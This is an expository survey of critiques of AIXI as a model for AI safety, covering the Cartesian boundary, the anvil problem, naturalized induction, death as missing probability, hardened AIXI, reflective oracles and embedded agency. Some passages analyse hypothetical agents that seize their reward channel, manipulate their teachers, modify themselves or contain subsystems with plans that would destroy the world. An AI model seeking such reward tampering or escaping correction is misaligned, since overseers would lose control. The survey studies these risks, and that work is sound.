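# Critiques of AIXI as a Model for AI Safety: Cartesian Boundaries and Embedded Agency

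## What AIXI is and how it separates agent from world (2000 to 2007)

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which combined two older theories. Sequential decision theory describes how to act when the probabilities are known. Algorithmic information theory measures the complexity of data by the length of the programs that produce them. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its environment. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, a calculation that no computer can carry out in full.

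AIXI also stands outside the world it acts on. It sends actions to the world and receives observations and rewards, and nothing else passes between the two. A real AI system is a physical object inside its world, which can damage or change it. Since 2008, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, and writers on the forum LessWrong have argued that this difference makes AIXI a poor guide to real systems. Hutter and his collaborators have answered with informal replies, theorems and modified agents. Much of the argument depends on details of AIXI's definition.

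*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, simple abstract computers used to define what is computable. In each cycle of their interaction, the agent writes an action, and the environment reads it and returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent might receive 1 when it wins a game and 0 after every other move. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over a lifetime of *m* cycles.

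If the agent knew the environment's program, it could work out the consequences of every possible course of action and take the best. Hutter considered this case unremarkable. The difficulty is acting well without knowing the program, and he addressed this with a theory of prediction from the 1960s.

### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff's theory predicts how a sequence of data will continue. It uses a universal Turing machine *U*, which can run any program. Suppose that coin flips supply the program, bit by bit. The probability that the machine's output then begins with a given string *x* is

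$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum runs over all programs *p* whose output starts with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. A string of a million ones has a very short program and so a high prior probability, while the shortest program for a random string has to spell the string out. To predict the next symbol, one discards the programs that contradict the data so far and lets the others vote in proportion to their weights.

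If the data come from a computable probability distribution, Solomonoff's predictions converge to the true probabilities, and the predictor does not need to know the distribution beforehand. The total expected squared error over an infinite run stays below about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for that distribution, plus a constant.

*M* is a semimeasure, so the probabilities of a string's one-symbol continuations may add up to less than the probability of the string. This happens because some programs print a few symbols and then compute forever without printing another. Suppose that *x* has probability 0.5, *x* followed by 0 has 0.3, and *x* followed by 1 has 0.15. The missing 0.05 is the probability that the data stop after *x*.

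### The AIXI formula

AIXI extends this predictor to an agent that acts. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the whole definition in one line. In cycle *k* the agent takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *a* stands for actions, *o* for observations and *r* for rewards. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

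The last sum runs over every program *q* that, given the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, outputs exactly the percepts *o*₁*r*₁ to *o*ₘ*r*ₘ. Each such program adds 2 raised to the power of minus its length, as in Solomonoff's theory. AIXI learns by excluding programs that conflict with what it has already perceived. Random environments need no separate treatment, because a mixture of deterministic programs can reproduce them.

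The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life. The sums over *o* and *r* average this total over all possible percepts, and each maximum selects the best action for its cycle. Maxima and sums alternate because the agent sees each percept before choosing its next action. The "arg" at the front means that the formula returns the best action rather than its value.

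Suppose that one cycle remains and that only two programs, *q*₁ (3 bits long) and *q*₂ (5 bits long), are consistent with the agent's experience so far. The agent can take action A or action B.

| Program | Length | Weight | Posterior probability | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q*₁ | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| *q*₂ | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0 | 3 |

Dividing the weights by their sum, 5/32, gives posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Action A has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and action B has 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. AIXI therefore picks A, and if it receives a reward of 1, it rules out *q*₂.

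The alternation starts to matter when two cycles are left, with the same payoffs in both. AIXI learns from the first reward which program is correct, so in the second cycle it can take A if *q*₁ is correct and B if *q*₂ is. The expected reward for that cycle is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Starting with A gives an expected total of 0.8 + 1.4 = 2.2, and starting with B gives 2.0. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance could expect at most 1.6.

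### Where the Cartesian boundary sits

Critics call the line between AIXI and its environment the Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. The boundary appears in the expression *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ), where each program *q* takes the actions as input and outputs percepts. No program in the sum produces an action, so none can explain why the agent acts as it does. In the example, *q*₁ and *q*₂ predict different percepts after A, but neither assigns any probability to A itself.

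The maximizations in AIXI's formula complete the separation between agent and world. The formula calculates the value of a current action by filling in each later action with the one that maximizes expected reward. This amounts to assuming that the same rule will still be running, unaltered, in the last cycle, whatever happens before then. An environment program can respond to an action in any computable way, including by giving zero reward forever after, but it cannot describe a cycle in which something other than the maximization chooses the action.

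Hutter pictures the agent and the environment as two machines that share one tape for actions and one for percepts. Each also has a private work tape that the other can neither read nor write, so the environment cannot access the agent's memory.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist". They mention a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but certainly does not believe that the game is simulating him. Hutter co-wrote the paper, so he and his critics agree on this description. His early papers do describe AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but he meant only that the two exchange actions and percepts. In the later debate, an embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it reasons about.

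### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypothesis class

AIXI considers every computable environment, but this does not let it discover its own place in the world, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of them.

The class consists of lower semicomputable environments, meaning that for each probability, some program can produce a series of estimates that rise towards the true value and never overshoot it. AIXI's weighted mixture of all these environments is also lower semicomputable, so its predictions lie inside the class. Its choices of action fall outside the class because AIXI must determine which of two expected rewards is larger, or whether they tie, and improving estimates may never reveal a tie.

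Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI with an unlimited lifetime, as Hutter had defined it, is not even limit computable, at least for some choices of the universal machine. This means that no program can generate a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually stays on the right one. One cause is ties between equally good actions. The other is that Hutter's definition of expected reward for an unlimited lifetime counts only futures in which percepts keep arriving forever. Leike and Hutter also showed that an agent is limit computable if it uses a different definition of expected reward and only has to choose actions within a small margin of the best.

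If AIXI's lifetime is fixed and finite, only finitely many histories can occur, so some program contains a finite table listing AIXI's action for each one. But no single program can produce the correct table for every lifetime.

The absence matters because a Bayesian learner such as AIXI typically does well only when the true environment is among its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies this to a world with two AIXIs. Each is part of the other's environment, so neither environment is lower semicomputable and both fall outside AIXI's hypothesis class. For a single agent, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes that AIXI cannot consider itself part of its environment. Researchers have since built variants that can, some using a device called a reflective oracle.

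Making the agent computable does not remove the difficulty. Hutter designed AIXI*tl*, a version with a time limit *t* and a length limit *l*, which works as follows:

1. Before its first cycle, it searches through all mathematical proofs up to a set length and collects the programs that provably never overstate the reward they can expect.
2. It discards every program longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle it runs all remaining programs on the history so far. A program that has not answered within *t* steps receives a rating of zero.
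4. It carries out the action of the program that promises the highest reward.

Hutter proved that this agent ranks at least as high as any program within the two limits that has a short enough proof that it does not overstate its expected reward. Programs are ranked by the reward they can justify. The agent's running time is about 2^*l* × *t* per cycle, and for *l* = 1,000 the factor 2^*l* is roughly 10³⁰¹. AIXI*tl* is a short program, but it far exceeds its own time limit, so it is not among the programs it compares. None of those programs has time to simulate it step by step, either.

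### Optimality, and the interest for AI safety

Hutter presented AIXI as a universal ideal, writing in 2003 that there are strong arguments for regarding it as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. His main claim, stated as an expectation rather than a theorem, was that no other program could learn or solve tasks in significantly fewer cycles. He proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. By 2012 he was calling AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, though more a definition than an algorithm.

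He had also shown why stronger guarantees are hard to get, using two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 1 brings a reward of 1 in every later cycle and action 0 brings no reward. In the other, the effects are reversed. An agent that does not know which environment it is in will lose all later reward in one of them, whichever action it chooses. No policy, including AIXI, can therefore be close to the best in every environment.

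In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) then proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy, some environments reward its choices and punish all others. They also showed that a badly chosen universal machine can make AIXI imitate almost any computable policy, however poor, and concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine. These results weaken the case for AIXI as an ideal but don't change the Cartesian boundary, because actions remain inputs under any universal machine.

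Safety researchers adopted AIXI, even though nobody can build it, because its definition is precise enough to prove things about. It is hard to discuss whether a highly intelligent machine would tamper with its own reward signal while "intelligent" has no agreed meaning, but for AIXI the question can be stated mathematically. Hutter made this argument in 2012, when he imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain and asked whether it would hack its reward system, manipulate its teachers, improve itself or commit suicide. He offered tentative answers and pointed out that a complete formal definition allows researchers to look for definite ones. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the resulting extensions of the framework, which researchers use to study goal alignment, self-modification, self-duplication and agents that alter their own observations. The approach is still in use,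 and *From AGI to ASI* calls it today's best understanding of machine superintelligence in the limit. Critics used the same precision to examine exactly what the formula leaves out, and their first complaint was that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own hardware.

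## The anvil problem and naturalized induction (2008 to 2025)

In a 2008 comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to a reader who had written that AIXI*tl* would amount to a working AI given enough computing time. He said that both AIXI and AIXI*tl* would sooner or later drop an anvil on their own heads as an experiment, since neither can represent an outside event that changes how it computes. Critics now call this the anvil problem. Yudkowsky added that the mathematics of AIXI assumes an agent can always recover what it has lost.

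AIXI's hypothesis class includes environments in which one action determines all later reward, so the claim about winning back losses is wrong as a description of AIXI. Hutter used two such environments to show the limits of any agent. Proofs that an agent will eventually do nearly as well as possible rely on losses being recoverable, and they fail where a single mistake can be permanent.

The claim about computation has held up better. Wyeth and Hutter agree that AIXI treats its policy as fixed, so that events in the environment never overwrite it. Concluding from this that AIXI would drop an anvil on itself takes further argument.

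### Bensinger's three symptoms

Rob Bensinger's LessWrong post *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) developed Yudkowsky's charge as a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. An earlier post of his had described three symptoms of AIXI's separation from its world. The first is "immortalism", in which AIXI predicts what it will perceive after something smashes its hardware, when it should predict that its perceptions will end. The second is "preference solipsism", in which AIXI values only its own input, which gives it a motive to seize its reward channel. Third, AIXI has no good reason to improve itself, because it does not recognize that changing its hardware would change its reasoning.

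Xia proposes several repairs, including a scanner that reports the state of the agent's own transistors. Bensinger answers that AIXI could learn to predict the scanner's readings but would still plan as if all its future actions came from an undamaged calculation.

Another proposal is for a supervisor to train AIXI by lowering its reward slightly whenever it lifts an anvil or walks towards a cliff. Bensinger objects that this covers only the dangers the supervisor recognizes. AIXI might also learn that punishments come when a hand is near a button, and predict that they will stop when nobody is there. Small punishments near the cliff's edge also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom, and if AIXI gives that possibility enough weight, jumping becomes worth trying.

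People learn about death largely from seeing others die. Bensinger doubts that AIXI could do the same, because it has no hypothesis in which it is the same kind of thing as the agents it observes. A commenter on his post offered a counterexample in which AIXI runs on several machines that are in different places and share their data. If one machine breaks, AIXI finds that it can no longer see or act there, and it could learn to protect the others for the sake of its rewards, even if it regards them only as useful tools.

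Bensinger accepted that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI started without a concept of death but eventually developed one. He expected it never would, because of how Solomonoff induction weighs hypotheses.

### Would halting programs help?

AIXI's mixture technically already contains programs that stop producing output, so the obvious repair, adding programs that halt so that AIXI can predict the end of its data, is already in place. This does not affect Bensinger's main argument, which is about how much weight such programs receive.

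For any program that has correctly predicted all of AIXI's percepts so far, there is a variant that makes the same predictions but stops when the anvil lands. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, the variant starts with 2⁻²⁰ of the original's weight, or about a millionth. The two programs agree on everything up to the impact, so no earlier observation can change this ratio, and AIXI can't learn from the impact because the impact destroys it.

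The weak point is the assumption that stopping needs an extra instruction. A commenter named Cyan argued that if AIXI has learned how its cameras and circuits work, the simplest continuation may be that a crushed circuit sends nothing. In that case, a program that predicts normal percepts after the impact would need a special exception for one piece of hardware. Another commenter replied that every program in AIXI's mixture already singles out that hardware, because it has to output the percepts that arrive there. Nobody in the exchange calculated which kind of program is shorter.

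However little weight AIXI gives to death, it will drop the anvil on itself only if some hypothesis predicts a gain from doing so. If all its other hypotheses predict that the anvil changes nothing, even a one-in-a-million chance of losing all future reward is enough to decide against dropping it.

Suppose that AIXI earns a reward of 0.9 per cycle, can earn at most 1, and has a million cycles left. One hypothesis, with a weight of one in a million, predicts a reward of 1 in every cycle after the anvil lands. This hypothesis adds 0.1 to the expected total reward for dropping the anvil. If the hypothesis that the data stop has the same weight, it subtracts 0.9, and AIXI leaves the anvil alone. If that hypothesis takes ten more bits to describe, it subtracts only about 0.001, and AIXI drops the anvil, provided that lifting it reduces its reward by less than about 0.1.

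Yudkowsky's prediction therefore depends on the relative lengths of two kinds of program, which vary with the choice of universal machine and what AIXI has already seen. He and Bensinger show that AIXI might destroy itself, but they do not prove that it will.

### Naturalized induction and bridge rules

Bensinger wanted to replace Solomonoff induction rather than repair it. MIRI researchers were looking for a theory in which a reasoner treats its own computations as processes in the physical world, and they called it naturalized induction.

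In Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis is a program whose output is the agent's percepts. Bensinger proposed splitting each hypothesis into a description of a physical world that may contain the agent and a bridge rule that links the agent's physical states to its percepts. Under one such rule, a certain voltage in a certain chip appears to the agent as a bright pixel. AIXI has a single fixed bridge rule, which equates its percepts with a program's output. A naturalized reasoner would compare different bridge rules and prefer simple worlds joined to simple rules. It could then conclude that an anvil would destroy the chip its perception depends on, much as it would for any other chip.

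Bensinger had no mathematics showing that such a prior would perform better than Solomonoff's, and he said it was reasonable to worry that the proposal might have worse flaws.

Bridge rules also complicate judgments of simplicity, as Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at MIRI, explained to Daniel Filan in the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The laws of physics may be short, but the rule that translates quantum fields into camera pixels is extremely long. An agent that judges hypotheses by the combined length of the laws and the bridge rule can therefore reach odd conclusions. If someone throws a towel over its camera, the agent may consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels turn black, after which a constant of nature changes. This exception takes very few bits to describe in terms of pixels, even though it is absurdly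 contrived in terms of particles and fields, because nothing about a covered camera is physically special.

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) presents a formal theory meant to avoid this. The agent's hypotheses describe the universe without reference to the agent's point of view. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in each hypothetical universe where that code is running. The inputs the code receives there are the percepts the agent should expect. In place of bridge rules, a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations a universe carries out. An anvil crushing the only computer that runs the code is then an ordinary physical event, after which the code no longer runs.

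The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory deals with worlds too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe exactly. The agent works with sets of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst-case result.

Kosoy reviewed *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year after its publication. It was still her best guess about naturalized induction, but she reported little progress on its open problems. She thought the strongest objection was to its monotonicity principle, which roughly means that running an additional computation can never make the world worse. Most people would think that running a mind in pain does make the world worse.

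### Replies from AIXI's defenders

Bensinger also published comments from three unnamed AIXI researchers. One argued that AIXI doesn't need a special concept of death, because for a reward maximizer the end of all percepts is equivalent to receiving the same blank observation and the same low reward forever. Programs can compute such a future, so AIXI already considers it. The researcher added that AIXI may still drop an anvil on itself before learning that this is harmful, but that any learner, including a human child, may make the same kind of mistake.

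This reply answers the objection that AIXI cannot represent the consequences of death, but not the argument that AIXI gives them little weight. Bensinger distinguished mistakes caused by a lack of data from mistakes caused by a bad prior. A child who drops something heavy on its foot lacks data, but he argued that AIXI would continue to misjudge its own destruction even after seeing evidence that would convince a person.

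Hutter has not published a direct answer to Bensinger, but Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who works with Hutter, summarized his view in a comment below Bensinger's post. Hutter thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice, because an agent can learn about its body by watching itself. A person writing on paper sees the hand, the pen and the words, and AIXI could likewise use its camera to build a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. By Wyeth's account, Hutter also points out that people long believed in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine.

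The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Pain discourages people from damaging their bodies long before they understand death, and parents watch over small children. Engineers could supervise AIXI in the same way and give it negative rewards as pain signals. Bensinger objected that relying on this would protect the agent only from dangers its teachers foresee. Hutter's exception also matters, because damage to the part of the hardware that produces AIXI's actions would have effects that AIXI cannot represent.

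### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) formalized death for AIXI in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI's beliefs form a semimeasure, which means that its probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than one. They interpreted the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies. An agent that receives no percept cannot act again, because its policy needs a percept to choose the next action.

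Martin and colleagues proved that, for a reward maximizer, this kind of death has the same value as entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. The agent's behavior therefore depends on the sign of its rewards. An agent that receives 0.9 per cycle loses reward by dying. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, it receives −0.1 per cycle, and death, still valued at 0, becomes the best outcome available. Subtracting a constant from all rewards normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but here it does because the value of death stays fixed at 0.

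These results about seeking and avoiding death concern an agent that already knows its true environment. AIXI has to learn its environment, and its experience can mislead it. Suppose every cycle carries a 10% risk of death, and AIXI compares this environment with a safe one that produces the same percepts. Each cycle it survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.9, so after 50 cycles they have fallen to about 0.5% of their starting value. Only AIXI's death would be evidence for the risky environment, and it cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of the risk along its actual path tends to zero, whatever the true risk is.

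AIXI becomes confident only about dangers it has already survived, so it does not come to regard every action as safe. If it has always stayed away from a cliff, it has no evidence that jumping is harmless, and it may keep its prior belief that the jump would kill it.

The weakest step in the argument is interpreting missing probability as death. The probability is missing because some programs stop producing output, and there is no obvious reason for them to stop when an anvil falls. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) wrote in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that they knew of no strong argument that the two events tend to coincide. Hutter also co-wrote the earlier paper.

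They suggested interpreting the shortfall as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible futures and judges each policy by the worst case. One of their examples shows how much this interpretation can matter. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first cycle's reward has a weight of one half, the second's a quarter, and so on.

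| Policy | Value if missing probability means death | Value if it means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Always take the risky action | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The values in the last column differ because the lowest reward in this environment is 1. The worst future the agent considers still yields 1 per cycle, so the risky action looks better. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future yields nothing and the two readings give the same values. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledged that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Under either reading, AIXI would still have to learn from its prior and its data that anvils are dangerous.

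### Corrupted actions and hardened AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter also disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could learn from brain surgery. When surgeons stimulate a patient's brain with electrodes and the patient's behaviour changes, people conclude that thinking is physical. The two eventually traced their disagreement to the fact that AIXI's definition doesn't specify how the agent should continue when its history contains actions it would not have chosen.

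Such a history can arise through action corruption, meaning any physical interference that makes the executed action differ from the chosen one. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation can flip bits in its computer and make it misbehave. Suppose that in a radioactive room the right action gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0, and that radiation turns the right action into the wrong one 40% of the time. Work outside the room gives a reward of 0.9. Five visits to the room might go as follows.

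| Visit | Chosen action | Executed action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | 1 |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| 3 | Right | Right | 1 |
| 4 | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| 5 | Right | Right | 1 |

If plain AIXI's history contains the executed actions, AIXI treats them all as its own choices. The right action has produced a reward of 1 every time, so AIXI plans to take it on its next visit, expects the same reward and goes back into the room. It will keep returning indefinitely, because it never predicts its own actions and so cannot learn that they will go wrong.

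Wyeth and Hutter's modified agent ignores the record of executed actions. In each cycle, it reconstructs its chosen actions by working out, from its percepts alone, what it would have chosen at every earlier step, starting from the first. It finds that choosing the right action earned a reward of 1 on only three of five visits, so it expects a reward of 0.6 and stays outside. Wyeth later named this agent hardened AIXI, after the hardening of electronics against radiation.

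He proved that the modification deals with corruption in general. Let *μ* be the true environment and let *f* be the rule, possibly random, by which interference turns chosen actions into executed ones. Let *μ*ᶠ be an environment that receives the chosen actions and applies *f* to them itself. Then

$$V_{\mu}^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{hardened}}} = V_{\mu^f}^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}$$

where *V* is expected total reward. On the left, hardened AIXI acts in the true environment while something corrupts its actions. On the right, ordinary AIXI acts without corruption in an environment that includes the interference. Every sequence of percepts has the same probability in both cases. The proof works because hardened AIXI's choices depend only on its percepts, so it makes no difference whether the interference happens inside the agent or outside it.

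If a program can compute the interference, *μ*ᶠ belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class, and AIXI can learn about it as it learns about anything else. The anonymous specialist argued similarly in 2014 that an environment that swaps one action for another is just a different computable environment. That is true for an agent that keeps track of its intended actions, as hardened AIXI is built to do.

The theorem covers corrupted actions, and Wyeth relies on an informal argument about training to extend it to self-preservation, such as avoiding anvils. Engineers would first tamper with the agent's hardware in small, reversible ways while it watched. The agent would learn that physical interference with a certain machine disrupts the effects of its choices, and by extension that crushing the machine might disrupt them permanently, perhaps leaving it with no reward at all. This requires the engineers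 to tamper safely before the agent has powerful tools, and it requires a physical computer that approximates AIXI very well.

Wyeth left open whether such an agent would try to gain computing power. With more computing time, a real approximation could recognize some of its past actions as mistakes. It might classify them as corrupted and conclude that more computing power reduces corruption. He could not prove this, because the approximation's choices may not converge steadily as computing time grows. Hardened AIXI also learns about its hardware only through interference with its actions, and may be unable to infer that it is part of the universe just from seeing that computers exist. Wyeth has since proposed self-reflective AIXI, which predicts its own actions as well as its percepts and can learn about corruption without reconstructing its past choices.

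## Embedded agency and AIXI variants that include themselves (2012 to 2025)

Hardened AIXI keeps the Cartesian boundary and treats damage to the agent as something that happens on the far side of it. Other researchers tried to describe the agent as part of its world from the start. The most radical attempt came early. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, put the agent's code and memory inside the environment, which can overwrite both, and then let the environment run the code as well. Such an agent has only as much computing time as its world provides. They defined its value as

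$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

where *π*ₜ is the agent's code and memory at step *t*, *ρ* is the probability that the environment produces them from what came before, *u* scores the history so far, and *γ*ₜ sets how much step *t* counts. AIXI's formula has a maximization for every cycle. This one has none, because the laws of the environment determine everything the agent does. The only choice left belongs to the designers, who pick the initial program, up to a fixed length.

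Orseau and Ring illustrated this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The agent is a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart. It scores 1 for every step the heart survives, which accounts for death without a special rule. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial program is the one whose heart lasts longest on average.

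However, the formula helps little with learning. As MIRI's Nate Soares pointed out, it requires a distribution *ρ* that already describes what the world is probably like. Wyeth and Hutter think the model captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is useful as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asked what problem an embedded agent should be solving. In his Heating Up game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take them all for a reward of 10. Cracking the box requires a very long computation, and if a thermometer in the box detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys the prizes and the reward is 0. AIXI's framework cannot express this game because its environments receive only the agent's actions. Two agents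 that send the same action must get the same reward, even if one produced too much heat while computing it.

Wyeth thinks the example is poor. If a real approximation of AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn from experience which ones produce heat. If it has no such control, the game is unfair, though it could still learn to predict the heat. He suggested a version in which overheating makes the hardware carry out unintended actions, which AIXI would never learn to expect.

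Soares also argued that a time limit would not help. A predictor that examines only programs within such a limit, as AIXI*tl* does, itself takes longer than the limit to run, so it gives zero probability to any world that contains it.

### Reflective oracles

An agent that models other agents as capable as itself faces a similar difficulty, even with unlimited computing power. If two players try to predict each other by running each other's programs, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever reaches a decision.

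Computer scientists often study such problems with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A halting oracle can determine whether an ordinary program will ever finish, but it cannot answer questions about programs that use the halting oracle. A stronger oracle can answer those questions, but not questions about programs that use the stronger oracle. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) avoided this hierarchy with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

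A question to the oracle names a program, an input and a number *p*, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. For a program that always finishes, the rules are:

- If the probability is greater than *p*, the oracle answers 1.
- If the probability is less than *p*, it answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random.

The third rule prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would return 1 and the program would always output 0. If it were below one half, the oracle would return 0 and the program would always output 1. Both are contradictions, so the probability must be exactly one half, and the oracle returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. For programs that may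 run forever, the oracle assigns the probability of never halting to 0 or 1 in a consistent way, which turns a semimeasure into a probability distribution.

Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs that can query a reflective oracle. To choose between two actions, it queries the oracle about which has the higher expected reward. If they tie, the oracle's answer may be random, which does no harm. A program with access to the oracle can carry out this procedure, so reflective AIXI belongs to the same class of programs as its hypotheses, and its environment may contain other reflective AIXIs.

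The version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles is also easier to compute than the original. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable. Their algorithm guesses the answers to the first few questions, runs the programs they concern for a few steps, and backtracks if the guesses conflict with the results. It then repeats this with more questions, more steps and greater precision. Its answers eventually settle, though nobody can tell when they have. Leike and Hutter had shown that plain AIXI with an unlimited lifetime is not limit computable.

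Belonging to the right class does not guarantee that an agent plays well. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein considered two reflective agents playing matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Neither agent knows the game. If each starts with a strong belief that leaving a certain routine will end all its future reward, both can follow their routines forever, although one of them would gain by changing. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this problem. Each picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts on it for a while before picking again. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, so that eventually no player can gain much by changing strategy alone.

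Fallenstein and her co-authors acknowledged that the real world contains no reflective oracles. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, added that all players must use the same oracle, an assumption they find hard to justify when the players are people. Reflective AIXI can model a copy of itself as another player, but it still treats its own actions as inputs and does not predict them.

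### Alexei, Emmy and four open problems

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) gave the MIRI critique its fullest form by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees on a screen and controls with buttons. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material as everything else in it. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant want an equally good theory of Emmy. They divide what is missing into four overlapping problems.

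| Problem | What holds for AIXI | Why it fails for Emmy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | The world is a function that turns actions into percepts | Her action is itself a fact about the world |
| Embedded world-models | The agent can consider every possible world in full detail | She is smaller than the world she has to model |
| Robust delegation | The same rule chooses every future action | She can change herself or build a successor |
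| Subsystem alignment | The agent is a single unit | Her parts can work against one another |

World-models raise problems besides a shortage of memory. AIXI predicts almost as well as any computable predictor even if its hypotheses don't include the true world, but the known guarantees about its actions require that they do. If the true world is missing, an agent's beliefs may oscillate forever. Emmy might also know the exact laws of physics but lack the time to work out what they imply. Bayesian learning can't represent this kind of ignorance, because it scores each hypothesis by its predictions, which requires knowing what those predictions are.

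Robust delegation means handing a goal to a more capable agent, which may be one's own future self. Emmy has to trust this agent even though she can't predict what it will do. If she trusts it because she trusts whatever her own reasoning can prove, her beliefs become inconsistent. If she trusts it without any reason, she may put off a task forever, always expecting to do it later. She may also make a small mistake in describing her goal, which a powerful successor will magnify.

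Problems can also start inside the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and creates a subsystem to raise money. The subsystem may propose plans that look purely profitable but would destroy the world. An agent can create such a subsystem by accident if it searches through a set of programs large enough to include some with goals of their own.

### The five-and-ten problem

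The decision-theory problem appears even in a trivial choice. Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. AIXI would try both actions in its model and take the ten. An embedded agent that knows its own program may already know which bill it will take. If it is certain that it will take the five, it assigns probability 0 to taking the ten, and its expected payoff given that it takes the ten is 0 divided by 0.

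Demski and Garrabrant describe a proof-based agent that does worse. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten. The agent receives whichever bill it takes.

Let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". The trouble arises as follows:

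1. Suppose that *P* has a proof. With enough time the agent finds it and, since 5 is more than 0, takes the five.
2. The first half of *P* is then true, because the agent took the five and got 5. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent did not take the ten.
3. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. The agent can prove this by going through the first two steps.
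4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*.
5. *P* therefore has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

Every step is valid, and the agent has proved nothing false. More time does not help, because a long search lets the agent find the proof.
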